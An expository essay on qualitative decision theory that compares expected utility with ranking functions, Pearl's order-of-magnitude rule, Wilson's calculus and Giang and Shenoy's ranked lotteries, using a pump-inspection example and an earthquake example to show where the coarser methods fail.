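# Qualitative and quantitative decision theory: what is lost when ranks or orders of magnitude replace expected utility

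## What does expected utility require, and why look for something coarser?

Decision theory studies how a person or organisation should choose among options whose results are uncertain. Its standard form, expected utility theory, uses probabilities to measure how likely each state of the world is and utilities to measure how good each result would be. For each option, one multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability, adds the products, and picks the option with the largest sum. Qualitative decision theory is a group of rival methods, many of which came out of artificial intelligence research in the 1990s, that do without some or all of those numbers. They use orders of magnitude, integer ranks, grades such as "likely" and "very likely", or bare orderings. These are easier to obtain, but they blur some differences that the numbers would have shown.

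### Acts, states and outcomes

The usual vocabulary comes from *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954). A state is a way the world may be, specified in every relevant detail. An outcome, which Savage calls a "consequence", is what results for the decision maker. An act is an option that assigns an outcome to each state. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still unbroken, that may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl yields a six-egg omelet in the state where the egg is good and no omelet in the state where it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the other five but leaves a saucer to wash. Throwing it away also protects them but wastes the egg if it is good.

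We can test other rules on an industrial version of the same problem. An operator has a pump that may be sound, worn or cracked. The operator can run it as it is, or pay for an inspection that catches any fault in time. There are two inspections, one expensive and one cheap, that do the same job. Costs are in thousands.

| Act | Sound (0.945) | Worn (0.05) | Cracked (0.005) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
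| Run on | 0 | 30 | 1,500 | 9.0 |
| Dear inspection | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Cheap inspection | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Write $P(s)$ for the probability of state $s$, $f(s)$ for the outcome of act $f$ in that state, and $u$ for utility. The expected utility of $f$ is then

$$EU(f)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

If utility is minus the cost, the best act is the one with the lowest expected cost. For running on, that cost is 0.945 × 0 + 0.05 × 30 + 0.005 × 1,500 = 0 + 1.5 + 7.5 = 9.0. The operator should buy the cheap inspection or, if it is unavailable, run on, by a margin of only 0.5. The state with probability 0.005 contributes five-sixths of the expected cost of running on.

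The theory does not require utility to be proportional to money. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, traces the point to Daniel Bernoulli, who argued in 1738 that each further unit of wealth is worth less than the one before. A merchant can therefore sensibly insure a cargo while knowing that the insurer expects to profit. Likewise, a small firm that would be ruined by a loss of 1,500 could sensibly pay 9.5 to avoid an expected cost of 9.0. The firm that owns the pump is large enough for disutility to be proportional to cost.

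### Why add the products at all?

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in 1944. They started from preferences between lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with stated probabilities, and assumed nothing about how strongly anyone feels. A mixture of two lotteries is a further lottery that yields one of them with some probability and the other with the rest. Their conditions, in a form close to the one Fishburn uses, are these:

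- Completeness: of any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option in the same proportion never changes their order.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixtures of A and C are better than B and others are worse.

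Preferences meet all four conditions exactly when some utility function's expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order. The core of Fishburn's proof uses each condition to assign a utility to any option B that lies between a good lottery G and a worse one H. Continuity ensures that some mixtures of G and H are better than B and some are worse. Independence ensures that a larger share of G always makes a mixture better. Completeness makes every mixture comparable with B, and transitivity keeps those comparisons consistent, so exactly one share of G makes the mixture as good as B. That share is defined as the utility of B.

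Suppose that B has utility 0.8, another option, D, has utility 0.4, and a fair coin is tossed to choose between them. Independence lets us replace B and D with their equivalent mixtures of G and H without making the coin toss any better or worse. The result is a mixture that gives G with probability 0.6, so the coin toss has utility 0.6, the average of 0.8 and 0.4. The same argument with other odds gives the weighted average. The adding in "expected utility" therefore comes from independence. Completeness and transitivity ensure that there is a single ranking to put numbers on, but without continuity, real numbers may not be able to represent it.

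The four conditions are not equally secure. The usual argument for transitivity is that people who violate it will pay for a series of trades that returns them to where they began. Completeness is harder to defend if a preference is a judgement, because a person may not have formed one. Savage was tempted to allow incomparable options but guessed that this would prove a blind alley. Fishburn regards continuity as more a concession to the real number system than a principle of rationality, though he grants it some common sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates that common sense with an example: many people think that no chance of death, however small, is worth ten dollars, yet the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

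Independence has drawn the best-known counterexample, which the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In one version there are a hundred tickets. The first choice is between 2,400 dollars for certain and a gamble that pays 2,500 on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the certain sum. The second choice differs only in that the 66 tickets on which both options paid 2,400 now pay nothing, which leaves 2,400 on 34 tickets against 2,500 on 33. Many of the same people now go for the 2,500. No utilities fit both choices. The first implies

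$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500)+0.01\,u(0),$$

and the second implies the reverse. Expected utility is thus a poor description of how people choose, and whether it is the right standard for them depends largely on whether one thinks the Allais choosers have made a mistake.

### When nobody supplies the probabilities

The pump does not come with known probabilities. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts. Two of his conditions on those preferences matter most for what follows.

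He introduced the sure-thing principle with a businessman who is wondering whether to buy a property before an election. The man would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and he would buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing. In its formal version, Savage's second postulate, the principle is that states in which two acts have the same outcome do not affect which act one should prefer. Suppose a service contract covered every bill for a worn pump. All three acts would then cost nothing in that state, and the operator could ignore it. If every act cost 300 there, the operator could ignore it just as well. Expected utility obeys the principle because

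$$EU(f)-EU(g)=\sum_s P(s)\,[u(f(s))-u(g(s))],$$

and a state with equal outcomes adds zero to the sum. The contribution runs the other way too: it is the sure-thing principle that allows the value of an act to break up into separate amounts, one per state, and so makes it the counterpart of independence. Liu (2017), in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2*, shows that the formal postulate is strictly stronger than the businessman's reasoning, so accepting the story does not commit anyone to the postulate.

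The other condition is strict dominance. If an act is at least as good as its rival in every state, and better in some state that the decision maker has not ruled out, the decision maker should prefer it. Expected utility satisfies this condition because every term in the sum above is then zero or positive, and at least one is positive. The cheap inspection strictly dominates the expensive one because it saves 3.5 in every state. The operator can see that it is better without knowing the probabilities or even the size of the saving. Such an easy choice is a good test for any theory that might round 6 and 9.5 to the same value.

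Savage reached strict dominance through his third postulate, which requires that learning which event has occurred neither reverse nor erase a preference between outcomes. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, prove that this postulate is equivalent to strict dominance when preferences are complete and transitive. They also note that the third postulate is logically independent of the second, the sure-thing principle. A decision rule can therefore satisfy either strict dominance or the sure-thing principle while violating the other, so one has to check a coarser rule for each.

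Both principles need a table that describes each outcome fully enough. Savage imagines someone who, choosing between a bathing suit and a tennis racket before a picnic, prefers the suit until learning that there will be no water. The preference seems to reverse only because "having a bathing suit" describes the outcome badly; sitting on dry land with a useless bathing suit is a different outcome from swimming. The states must also be independent of the acts. A smoker who takes length of life as the state could argue that smoking dominates quitting because it is more pleasant at every length of life, but this overlooks the effect of smoking on how long one lives. An inspection does not crack the pump, so the table above meets this requirement.

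Savage's remaining postulates let us derive numerical probabilities from preferences. One requires that a person's choice of which of two events to bet on not depend on the prize. "More probable" can then be defined by such choices: someone who would rather bet a dollar on the brown egg being good than on the white one thinks the brown one is more likely to be good. Another postulate rules out indifference to everything. The last makes the states finely divisible, as they would be if one could always toss a coin a few more times, so that the ordering of events by probability fits exactly one set of numerical probabilities. This derivation requires a very large number of preferences, because Savage's acts include every possible assignment of outcomes to states. The pump's operator, for example, must have a view on an act that costs 1,500 if the pump is sound and nothing if it is cracked.

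### What a mere ordering leaves out

Utility has no natural zero or unit. Fishburn proves that two utility functions rank all lotteries with finitely many outcomes in the same way exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, $u'=au+b$ with $a>0$. Utility is then said to be measured on an interval scale. The operator can change currency or add a fixed fee to every entry in the table without changing which act is best, but the ratios between differences in utility must stay fixed. One could measure these ratios with lotteries. If a certain loss of 30 is exactly as bad as a 2 per cent chance of losing 1,500, then the utility of losing 30 lies 2 per cent of the way down from the utility of losing nothing to that of losing 1,500.

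An ordinal utility function keeps only the order of the outcomes. Any numbers in the right order will do, so expected values computed from them are meaningless. Changing 1,500 to 800 in the pump table leaves the order of the outcomes the same, with a cracked pump still the worst, but the expected cost of running on falls to 5.5, which makes it the best of the three acts. Changing 1,500 to 1,700 instead raises that expected cost to 10, which makes running on the worst act. The same ordering of the outcomes is thus compatible with three different orderings of the acts. Only the preference for the cheap inspection over the expensive one holds under every change of this kind.

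Knowing that a pump is most likely sound, less likely worn and least likely cracked also doesn't settle whether to inspect it. If the probability of wear is 0.05, running the pump without inspecting it has an expected cost of 1.5 plus 1,500 times the probability of a crack. This is better than the cheap inspection if the probability of a crack is below 0.003, and better than the expensive one if it is below about 0.0053.

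### Reasons for wanting less

Those thresholds show how hard it can be to get the numbers. To choose between running on and the expensive inspection, the operator would have to know that the chance of a crack is 0.005 and not 0.0054, and few engineers could honestly claim to know that. This alone is a weak objection, because when a choice depends on the fourth decimal place, a mistake loses little expected utility. The objection is stronger when there are thousands of states and someone has to supply a number for each. Savage conceded that his theory, taken to its limit, would have a person survey every possible policy for a whole life, and that no one can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. He proposed cutting the problem down to a "small world", but admitted that he had no general rule for choosing one.

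Another reason to look for something coarser is that a one-off decision may come with too little evidence for precise probabilities. For a new kind of pump there may be no record of failures, and a probability such as 0.005 is then more precise than anybody's knowledge justifies. The fact that a decision happens only once is a weaker objection to expected utility. The operator who runs on will pay 0, 30 or 1,500, and never the average of 9.0, but the conditions set out by von Neumann and Morgenstern and by Savage apply to a single choice. A critic who rejects expected utility for one-off decisions has to reject at least one of those conditions.

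Artificial intelligence researchers looked for something coarser than expected utility because planning systems of the period stored knowledge as goals and as rules that allow exceptions, such as "pumps are normally sound". People who give instructions or ask for advice also tend to speak in general terms, without numbers. Pearl (1993), in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, proposed a decision-theoretic account of sentences of the form "you ought to do A, if C" as a foundation for planning under uncertainty. Tan and Pearl (1994), in *Qualitative Decision Theory*, let a user state conditional desires of varying strength, with more specific desires overriding general ones. Boutilier (1994), in *Toward a Logic for Qualitative Decision Theory*, built a logic of preference and normality from which a program could derive its own goals.

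Boutilier acknowledged that, without numbers, a decision-maker needs a criterion other than expected utility. His logic can express maximin, which judges an act by its worst outcome, and maximax, which judges it by its best. Over all three states of the pump, maximin selects the cheap inspection and maximax selects continuing to run the pump. If the cheap inspection is unavailable, maximin selects the expensive one, even if the chance of a crack is one in a billion.

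Most replacements for expected utility keep more information than that. One kind keeps the order of magnitude of each probability and utility, or gives each state an integer rank for how surprising it would be. Another puts likelihood and value on a common ordinal scale, where one can compare levels and take their maximum or minimum but cannot add them. A third orders states by plausibility and, separately, outcomes by value, with no common scale for comparing the two.

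## How do you calculate with orders of magnitude?

Scientific notation splits a number into its leading digits and a power of ten: 1,500 is 1.5 × 10³, and 0.005 is 5 × 10⁻³. Order-of-magnitude methods keep only the power. They suit an engineer who has no grounds for choosing between 0.005 and 0.0054 but is confident that cracks affect between one pump in a thousand and one in a hundred. They also make the arithmetic easy enough to do in one's head, because multiplying numbers only requires adding their exponents, and adding numbers only requires keeping the largest exponent.

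### Ranks of disbelief

Probabilities never exceed 1, so their powers of ten are zero or negative. It is convenient to drop the minus sign and let the integer go up as an event gets more surprising. This integer is the event's rank, or degree of disbelief. A ranking function, usually written κ (kappa), gives every state a rank, and at least one state must have rank 0. Rank 0 marks a serious possibility, and an infinite rank marks an impossibility. A proposition such as "the pump is faulty" takes the lowest rank among the states in which it is true, and the rank of B given A is a difference:

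$$\kappa(A)=\min_{s\in A}\kappa(s),\qquad \kappa(B\mid A)=\kappa(A\wedge B)-\kappa(A).$$

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced these functions in 1988 to describe how plain beliefs change with new evidence, and he did not need probabilities to define them. For readers who do start from probabilities, Darwiche and Goldszmidt (2013), in *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning* (first presented in 1994), give a translation. Pick a small number ε and assign to a probability $p$ the rank $k$ for which

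$$\varepsilon^{k+1}<p\le\varepsilon^{k}.$$

With ε = 0.1, a sound pump (probability 0.945) has rank 0, a worn one (0.05) rank 1 and a cracked one (0.005) rank 2. "The pump is faulty" has rank 1, the lower of the ranks for worn and cracked. If the operator learns from a rattle that the pump is faulty, the conditional rank of a crack is 2 − 1 = 1. The exact probabilities, 0.055 for a fault and about 0.09 for a crack given a fault, both fall in the band for rank 1.

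The minimum and the subtraction come from ordinary algebra. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, write each probability as a polynomial in ε and keep only the lowest exponent, because that term dominates when ε is small. Take two positive quantities whose leading terms are $a\varepsilon^m$ and $b\varepsilon^n$, with $m<n$. Then

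$$a\varepsilon^m+b\varepsilon^n=\varepsilon^m\,(a+b\,\varepsilon^{n-m}),\qquad a\varepsilon^m\cdot b\varepsilon^n=ab\,\varepsilon^{m+n}.$$

As ε shrinks, the second term in the bracket vanishes, so the sum has exponent $m$, the smaller of the two. If $m=n$, the coefficients add to $a+b$ and the exponent is still $m$. Products add exponents and quotients subtract them, which is why conditional probability, a quotient, becomes a difference of ranks.

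Goldszmidt and Pearl count a proposition as believed if its negation has rank 1, strongly believed if its negation has rank 2, and very strongly believed at rank 3. These beliefs combine as people expect. The operator believes that the pump is not worn and that it is not cracked, and therefore believes that it is sound. A probability threshold does not guarantee this. At a threshold of 0.95, "not worn" (0.95) and "not cracked" (0.995) both pass, but "sound" (0.945) fails. The drawback, which Goldszmidt and Pearl acknowledge, is that with ranks, many small probabilities never add up to a large one.

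Much of this literature calls ranks qualitative, but they carry more information than an ordering. Wilson (2013), in *An Order of Magnitude Calculus* (first presented in 1995), points out that the differences between ranks matter when one conditions on evidence. Moving the cracked pump from rank 2 to rank 5 would leave the three states in the same order, but given the rattle, a crack would then have rank 4 instead of rank 1.

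### Pearl's rule

Pearl extended the existing method of ranking probabilities by order of magnitude to utilities. According to Parsons and Green's *Argumentation and qualitative decision making*, he was the first to attempt this. An outcome has utility rank $+i$ if its utility is of order $1/\varepsilon^i$ and rank $-i$ if its utility is of order $-1/\varepsilon^i$. In the simplest version, "very desirable" has rank +1, "bearable" has rank 0 and "very undesirable" has rank −1.

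A state with rank $k$ and an outcome with utility rank $i$ contributes a probability of order $\varepsilon^k$ times a utility of order $1/\varepsilon^i$, and the product is of order $1/\varepsilon^{i-k}$. Each rank of surprise thus cancels one rank of utility. Write $W_i^+$ for the set of states in which the act has an outcome of rank $+i$, and $W_i^-$ for those in which the outcome has rank $-i$. Pearl's two integers are the orders of the largest good contribution and the largest bad one:

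$$n^+=\max_i\,[0,\;i-\kappa(W_i^+)],\qquad n^-=\max_i\,[0,\;i-\kappa(W_i^-)].$$

The zeros mean that a contribution of order 1 or less has no effect. The ranks in these formulas are those that would hold after the act, since acting can change what is likely. Pearl sets the value of the act at $n^+-n^-$, unless the two integers are equal and positive, in which case he calls the value "ambiguous".

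That verdict is needed because two terms of opposite sign can cancel. If the leading terms are $C_+/\varepsilon^n$ and $-C_-/\varepsilon^n$, their sum is $(C_+-C_-)/\varepsilon^n$, and its sign depends on the coefficients, which the method discards. If the coefficients are equal, the sum may even be of a lower order. This problem can't arise with costs alone, because they all have the same sign.

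Wilson found an error in the subtraction in Pearl's formula. Suppose that two states both have rank 0 and that an act has utility rank +4 in one and −3 in the other. The formula gives 4 − 3 = 1, meaning an expected utility of order $1/\varepsilon$. But adding a term of order $1/\varepsilon^4$ to one of order $-1/\varepsilon^3$ gives a sum of order $1/\varepsilon^4$. Anyone using the printed formula would therefore reject this act in favor of a guaranteed outcome of rank 2, which is worse by two orders of magnitude. Wilson's amended version gives $n^+$ if that is the larger integer, $-n^-$ if $n^-$ is larger, and 0 if both are zero. Wilson thinks Pearl must have meant this, and the two versions agree whenever one of the integers is zero.

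One of them is zero in Pearl's own example, the advice "if it is cloudy, you ought to take an umbrella". Pearl reads "ought" as the claim that doing the thing has a higher utility rank than doing nothing. The example has three true-or-false facts (cloud, rain, having an umbrella), so it has eight states. Rain from a clear sky has rank 1, and every other state has rank 0. Being in the rain without an umbrella has utility rank −1, and everything else has 0. Suppose it is cloudy.

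- If you take the umbrella, being caught in the rain without one has infinite rank. Both integers are then 0, and so is the value.
- If you leave matters alone, being caught without one has rank 0. This gives $n^-$ = 1 − 0 = 1, and the value is −1.

Since 0 is greater than −1, you ought to take the umbrella. This advice requires only a serious possibility that you would otherwise be without one, and nothing in the example makes that likely. Under a clear sky, being caught has rank 1, so $n^-$ = 1 − 1 = 0 and you no longer have a reason to take the umbrella. You would have a reason again if a soaking had utility rank −2. Tan and Pearl's framework, published a year later, also lets surprising states affect the decision when their outcomes are extremely good or bad.

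The same calculation supports the advice that if it is cloudy and you have no umbrella, you ought to stop the rain. Pearl raises this as an objection to his own method. Ranks of belief and utility contain no information about what a person can control, so a separate causal model has to supply it.

In the three-level version, an act is ambiguous if both disaster and enormous success are serious possibilities. Pearl suggests giving such an act the rank of a disaster, −1, because people often say "ought" to steer someone away from such a gamble, as in "you ought to invest in something safer". This convention is optional, and he considers other attitudes legitimate. It can give two acts the same rank even when one is clearly better. If one act brings disaster in both of two unsurprising states, and another brings disaster in the first but enormous success in the second, both get −1, although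 the second act is no worse in the first state and far better in the other.

Wilson's calculus records how large the ambiguous sum could be. If an act has utility ranks +2 and −2 in two unsurprising states, its expected utility could be positive or negative, but only on a scale of $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the act is clearly better than a certain outcome of rank −5. Wilson's calculus ranks the two correctly, whereas Pearl's rule gives no preference between them.

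### The pump in powers of ten

The operator's costs are easy to round down to powers of ten. A cost of 1,500 has order 3, 30 has order 1, and 9.5 and 6 both have order 0. Subtracting a state's rank from the order of its cost gives the order of that state's contribution to the expected cost, and the largest contribution determines the order of the total.

| Act | Sound (rank 0) | Worn (rank 1) | Cracked (rank 2) | Order of expected cost |
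|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on | no cost | 1 − 1 = 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| Dear inspection | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |
| Cheap inspection | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |

In Pearl's terms, running on has value −1 and both inspections have value 0. The two inspections tie, although the cheap one saves 3.5 in every state, so the rule fails the test of strict dominance. The rule also ranks the expensive inspection above running on, although its expected cost is higher, 9.5 against 9.0. This happens because the cracked state contributes 7.5 to the expected cost of running on, a contribution of order 0, but rounding the probability and the cost separately raises the order to 1.

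The method works much better when the numbers are far apart. After the rattle, the ranks of "worn" and "cracked" fall to 0 and 1, and the order of running on becomes the larger of 1 − 0 and 3 − 1, which is 2. The exact expected cost is 9.0 divided by 0.055, or about 164, which is also of order 2. Either inspection is clearly better than running on, and seeing this doesn't require precise probabilities.

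Like strict dominance, the sure-thing principle fails in the rank calculation. Suppose, as before, that every act costs 300 if the pump is worn. Under expected utility, the operator can ignore that state when comparing acts. In the rank calculation, it contributes 2 − 1 = 1 to every act, which is as much as a crack contributes to running on, so all three acts now have order 1 and the preference for inspecting disappears. Pearl lists a sure-thing principle among the few principles that his account of "ought" satisfies: if you ought to do A given C, and also given not-C, then you ought to do A. Savage's businessman reasons this way, but the formal postulate is stronger.

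A change of currency can also change the result. If every cost in the table is 1.5 times as large, the inspections cost 14.25 and 9. The expensive inspection then moves up to order 1 and ties with running on, which leaves the cheap one as the only best act. If every cost is twice as large, all three acts tie at order 1. The choice of currency should not matter, since the ranking by expected utility is the same in any currency.

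### How far off can a rounded product be?

Let a probability be $x\cdot10^{-k}$, with $0.1 < x \le 1$, and a loss be $y\cdot10^{i}$, with $1 \le y < 10$. Their product is $xy\cdot10^{i-k}$. The calculation keeps only the exponent $i-k$ and drops $xy$, which can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 10, so the two orders fix the product only to within a factor of 100.

The pump example can come close to both extremes. A crack with probability 0.0011 and cost 1,001 contributes about 1.1 to the expected cost, while one with probability 0.01 and cost 9,900 contributes 99. Both have rank 2 and cost order 3, so the rule gives the same advice. In the milder case, if wear has probability 0.011 and cost 10, continuing to run the pump has an expected cost of about 1.2. An operator who followed the rule would pay almost eight times that for the expensive inspection. Rounding can therefore lead to expensive mistakes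 as well as wrong choices in close cases, such as 9.0 against 9.5.

The error for base $b$ is a factor of $b^2$, so a smaller base reduces it. In powers of two, the products are accurate to within a factor of four. The cracked state has rank 7 and the worn state rank 4. Running on and the expensive inspection both have order 3, and the cheap inspection, with order 2, correctly comes out best. But someone who can say that a crack has rank 7 rather than 8 is close to giving a numerical probability.

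Another remedy is to track the uncertainty that rounding introduces. Nayak (1993), in *Order of Magnitude Reasoning using Logarithms*, describes NAPIER, a program that finds which terms in an engineer's equations are small enough to drop. It rounds every quantity down to a power of the base. If two quantities have orders $n_1$ and $n_2$, the order of their product is either $n_1+n_2$ or $n_1+n_2+1$, and NAPIER carries both possibilities forward. For the pump, the same approach gives an expected cost between 1.1 and 110 for running on, and between 1 and 10 for each inspection. These ranges overlap, so the rounded numbers don't support any advice to the operator.

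Even NAPIER assumes that adding a quantity of lower order never changes the order of the larger one. Nayak calls this a heuristic, and it can fail. For example, 9.5 has order 0 and 0.9 has order −1, but their sum, 10.4, has order 1. The full method is also slow when many equations interact. On models of ten electromechanical devices, it finished only the two smallest within an hour, and each of those took more than 40 minutes.

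### What if the base is infinitely large?

All these rounding errors arise because a base such as ten is only moderately large. Goldszmidt and Pearl avoid them by treating ε as infinitesimal, or smaller than every positive real number. They add and multiply the polynomials exactly and let ε go to zero only at the end. Wilson does this without assuming infinitely small numbers, by treating ε as an unknown small probability and counting one quantity as larger than another if it is larger for every sufficiently small ε. An event of rank 2 is then about as improbable as two independent events of rank 1 both happening.

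To see what this reading assumes, we can write the pump's own numbers in terms of ε. Let the probability of wear be 0.5ε and that of a crack 0.5ε², and let the costs be 3/ε and 1.5/ε³. At ε = 0.1 these are the operator's figures: 0.05, 0.005, 30 and 1,500. The expected cost of running on is

$$0.5\varepsilon\cdot\frac{3}{\varepsilon}+0.5\varepsilon^2\cdot\frac{1.5}{\varepsilon^3}=1.5+\frac{0.75}{\varepsilon}.$$

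This equals 9.0 at ε = 0.1 and 76.5 at ε = 0.01, and it grows without limit as ε shrinks. The expensive inspection costs 9.5 whatever the value of ε, so it is better than running on whenever ε is below about 0.094. The rank calculation gives the right answer for every pump in that range, but the operator's pump, at 0.1, is just outside it.

The infinitesimal reading therefore assumes that the step from one order to the next is larger than any ratio between leading digits and larger than the number of terms in any sum. Then doubling every cost changes nothing, and rounding before calculating gives the same result as rounding afterward. This assumption is false for real probabilities. Darwiche and Goldszmidt stress that practitioners have to choose a finite ε, and that a large ε can cause rounding errors while a very small one leaves hardly any information in the ranks. At ε = 0.001, all three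 states of the pump have rank 0, and the operator can no longer express that cracks are rare.

Two experiments on diagnosing a car that will not start suggest that the approximation is often good enough for beliefs. Darwiche and Goldszmidt converted a network of numerical probabilities into ranks and compared the results for eight sets of symptoms. With ε = 0.2, both methods put the faults in the same order in all eight cases, apart from ties. With ε = 0.02, the two most likely faults changed places in three cases. Henrion, Provan and colleagues ran 116 test cases at ε = 0.1 in *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013, first presented in 1994). When the average prior probability of the faults was about 0.03 or less, ranks identified the true fault about as well as numerical probabilities did. At averages of 0.09 and 0.21, ranks did much worse.

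Darwiche and Goldszmidt took their results as a sign that precise numbers may not matter for recommending repairs. That goes further than the evidence, because neither experiment involved multiplying a probability by a cost. Mistaking a probability of 0.005 for 0.01 hardly affects a diagnosis, but with 1,500 at stake it adds 7.5 to the expected cost of running on, which is more than the cheap inspection costs.

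The tie between the two inspections, by contrast, remains however small ε becomes, because 6, 9.5 and the 3.5 between them are all ordinary finite amounts. Wilson proves that the calculus ranks one option above another exactly when the first is better under every assignment of numbers consistent with the orders. The numbers for each option may vary independently, so two costs of order 0 could as easily be 9.5 and 6 as 6 and 9.5. Pearl could reply that he set out to explain "ought", which he reserves for substantial improvements, and that nobody "ought" to save 3.5 when 1,500 is at stake. That is a reasonable account of the word, but it gives an operator with two quotes for the same inspection no reason to take the lower one.

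## Can ranked beliefs support a utility theory of their own?

Pearl's rule and Wilson's calculus treat ranks as rounded probabilities, so every disagreement with expected utility counts as an error. Ranks might instead represent belief without being approximations of probabilities. In *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, Spohn (2017) rejects the view that believing something means giving it a probability infinitely close to 1. He would bet his life on a proposition with that probability, but not on most of the things he believes. He also describes a way to measure ranks without mentioning bets or probabilities. People report what they would believe after various changes of mind, and coherent answers determine all their ranks up to the choice of a unit. Someone who takes this view still has to justify a particular way of combining ranks with values, and can't appeal to probability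 to do so.

Giang and Shenoy (2013), in *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs* (first presented in 2000), looked for that reason in conditions on preferences between lotteries, where von Neumann and Morgenstern had found theirs.

### Lotteries with ranks in place of probabilities

A ranked lottery is a list of prizes, each with a rank, and at least one prize must have rank 0. For example, running the pump without an inspection is a lottery with no cost at rank 0, a cost of 30 at rank 1 and a cost of 1,500 at rank 2. A prize may itself be a lottery.

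A standard lottery can yield only the best prize or the worst. We can write it as $(x,y)$, where $x$ is the rank of the best prize and $y$ the rank of the worst. At least one of the two numbers must be 0. Someone who faces $(0,3)$ believes that the best prize will come and would be surprised to degree 3 by the worst. Someone who faces $(3,0)$ believes the reverse, and someone who faces $(0,0)$ has no belief either way.

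Giang and Shenoy assume six axioms:

- Ordering of prizes: the person can order all the prizes from best to worst.
- Reduction: a lottery over lotteries is as good as the simple lottery with the same final ranks. Ranks add along each path, and a prize at the end of several paths takes the lowest total.
- Substitution: replacing any part of a lottery with something equally good makes no difference.
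- Quasi-continuity: every prize is exactly as good as some standard lottery.
- Ordering of lotteries: preference among all lotteries is complete and transitive.
- Monotonicity: among standard lotteries, firmer belief in the best prize is better and firmer belief in the worst prize is worse.

Monotonicity puts the standard lotteries in a single order from best to worst. The order starts with (0, ∞), which is the best prize for certain, runs through …, (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), …, and ends with (∞, 0), the worst prize for certain. Completeness is an assumption here, as it was for von Neumann and Morgenstern.

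### The value of a ranked lottery

From these axioms Giang and Shenoy prove that every lottery has a utility, which is a pair of the same form, and that preference follows the ladder. If a lottery yields $L_1,\dots,L_k$ with ranks $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_k$, then

$$U=\min_i\,\{\delta_i+U(L_i)\}.$$

Here one adds each rank to both members of the corresponding pair, then takes the minimum of the left-hand members and the minimum of the right-hand members. As in all rank arithmetic, addition replaces multiplication and taking the minimum replaces summing.

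The proof closely follows von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Each prize is equivalent to some standard lottery by quasi-continuity, so we can replace the prize with that lottery by substitution. This gives a lottery over standard lotteries, which we can then reduce to a single standard lottery. The two ranks in that final lottery are the two minima in the formula.

To apply this to the pump, the operator has to judge which standard lottery matches each cost. No cost is (0, ∞) and a cost of 1,500 is (∞, 0). Suppose the operator thinks that paying 30 is exactly as bad as a lottery in which paying 1,500 has rank 1, so that its pair is (0, 1). This agrees with the numbers in powers of ten, because 30 is 2 per cent of 1,500. The same rounding would put both inspections at (0, 2), but an operator who prefers paying 6 to paying 9.5 can't accept that, since by transitivity the two costs would then be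 equally good. Let the expensive inspection be (0, 2) and the cheap one (0, 3). The value of running on is then

$$\min\{0+(0,\infty),\;1+(0,1),\;2+(\infty,0)\}=\min\{(0,\infty),(1,2),(\infty,2)\}=(0,2).$$

The cheap inspection ranks first, and running on ties with the expensive inspection, their expected costs differing by only 0.5. This ranking is better than the one from the order-of-magnitude calculation, which tied the two inspections and put running on last. The improvement comes from asking the operator to compare the costs directly instead of rounding each one.

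We could number the rungs of the ladder with a single integer, $y-x$, but we need the pair to calculate a lottery's value. For example, a lottery in which the prizes (0, 3) and (2, 0) both have rank 0 has the value (0, 0). On the single scale, the prizes are worth 3 and −2 and the lottery is worth 0, which is neither the minimum nor the maximum of the prizes' values.

The utility pairs have a natural zero and unit, which ordinary utility lacks. Giang and Shenoy prove this by showing that there are exactly $m+1$ standard lotteries from (0, 0) up to (0, $m$) and $m+1$ places to put them, so the scale cannot be stretched or shifted. Spohn points out that utilities therefore change with the unit used to measure ranks. Doubling every rank requires doubling every pair, which leaves all the comparisons the same. The best outcome always has infinite utility, which Spohn considers embarrassing at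 first sight, but (0, ∞) only means that the worst outcome is impossible when the best is certain. Other outcomes can still outweigh a chance of the best one.

### A house in an earthquake zone

Giang and Shenoy give the example of a homeowner deciding how strong an earthquake her new house should withstand. Seismologists can't predict major earthquakes, so she has no probabilities, but she does have beliefs. She expects an earthquake of intensity 4 on the 12-point Mercalli scale, and other intensities would surprise her to varying degrees. She also matches each intensity with a standard lottery between no damage and complete destruction.

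| Intensity | Utility pair | Rank | Pair plus rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, ∞) | 4 | (4, ∞) |
| 1 | (0, 7) | 3 | (3, 10) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 2 | (2, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 4 | (2, 0) | 0 | (2, 0) |
| 5 | (3, 0) | 1 | (4, 1) |
| 12 | (21, 0) | 7 | (28, 7) |

In the last column, the lowest left-hand number is 1, from intensity 3, and the lowest right-hand number is 0, from intensity 4. Intensities 6 to 11 have higher numbers in both places. The value is therefore (1, 0), between the pairs for intensities 3 and 4, which Giang and Shenoy call slightly unacceptable. They conclude that she should build a house that can survive intensity 4.

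That advice doesn't follow from the theorem, which compares options. The calculation evaluates only one prospect and leaves out the cost of a stronger house.

The value is also insensitive to disaster. Suppose the homeowner comes to regard an earthquake of intensity 12 as no more surprising than one of intensity 4. Its rank falls from 7 to 0, and its entry in the last column becomes (21, 0). Neither minimum changes, so the prospect is still worth (1, 0). The right-hand number was already 0 because she expects something unacceptable, and the left-hand number depends only on the easiest route to something better.

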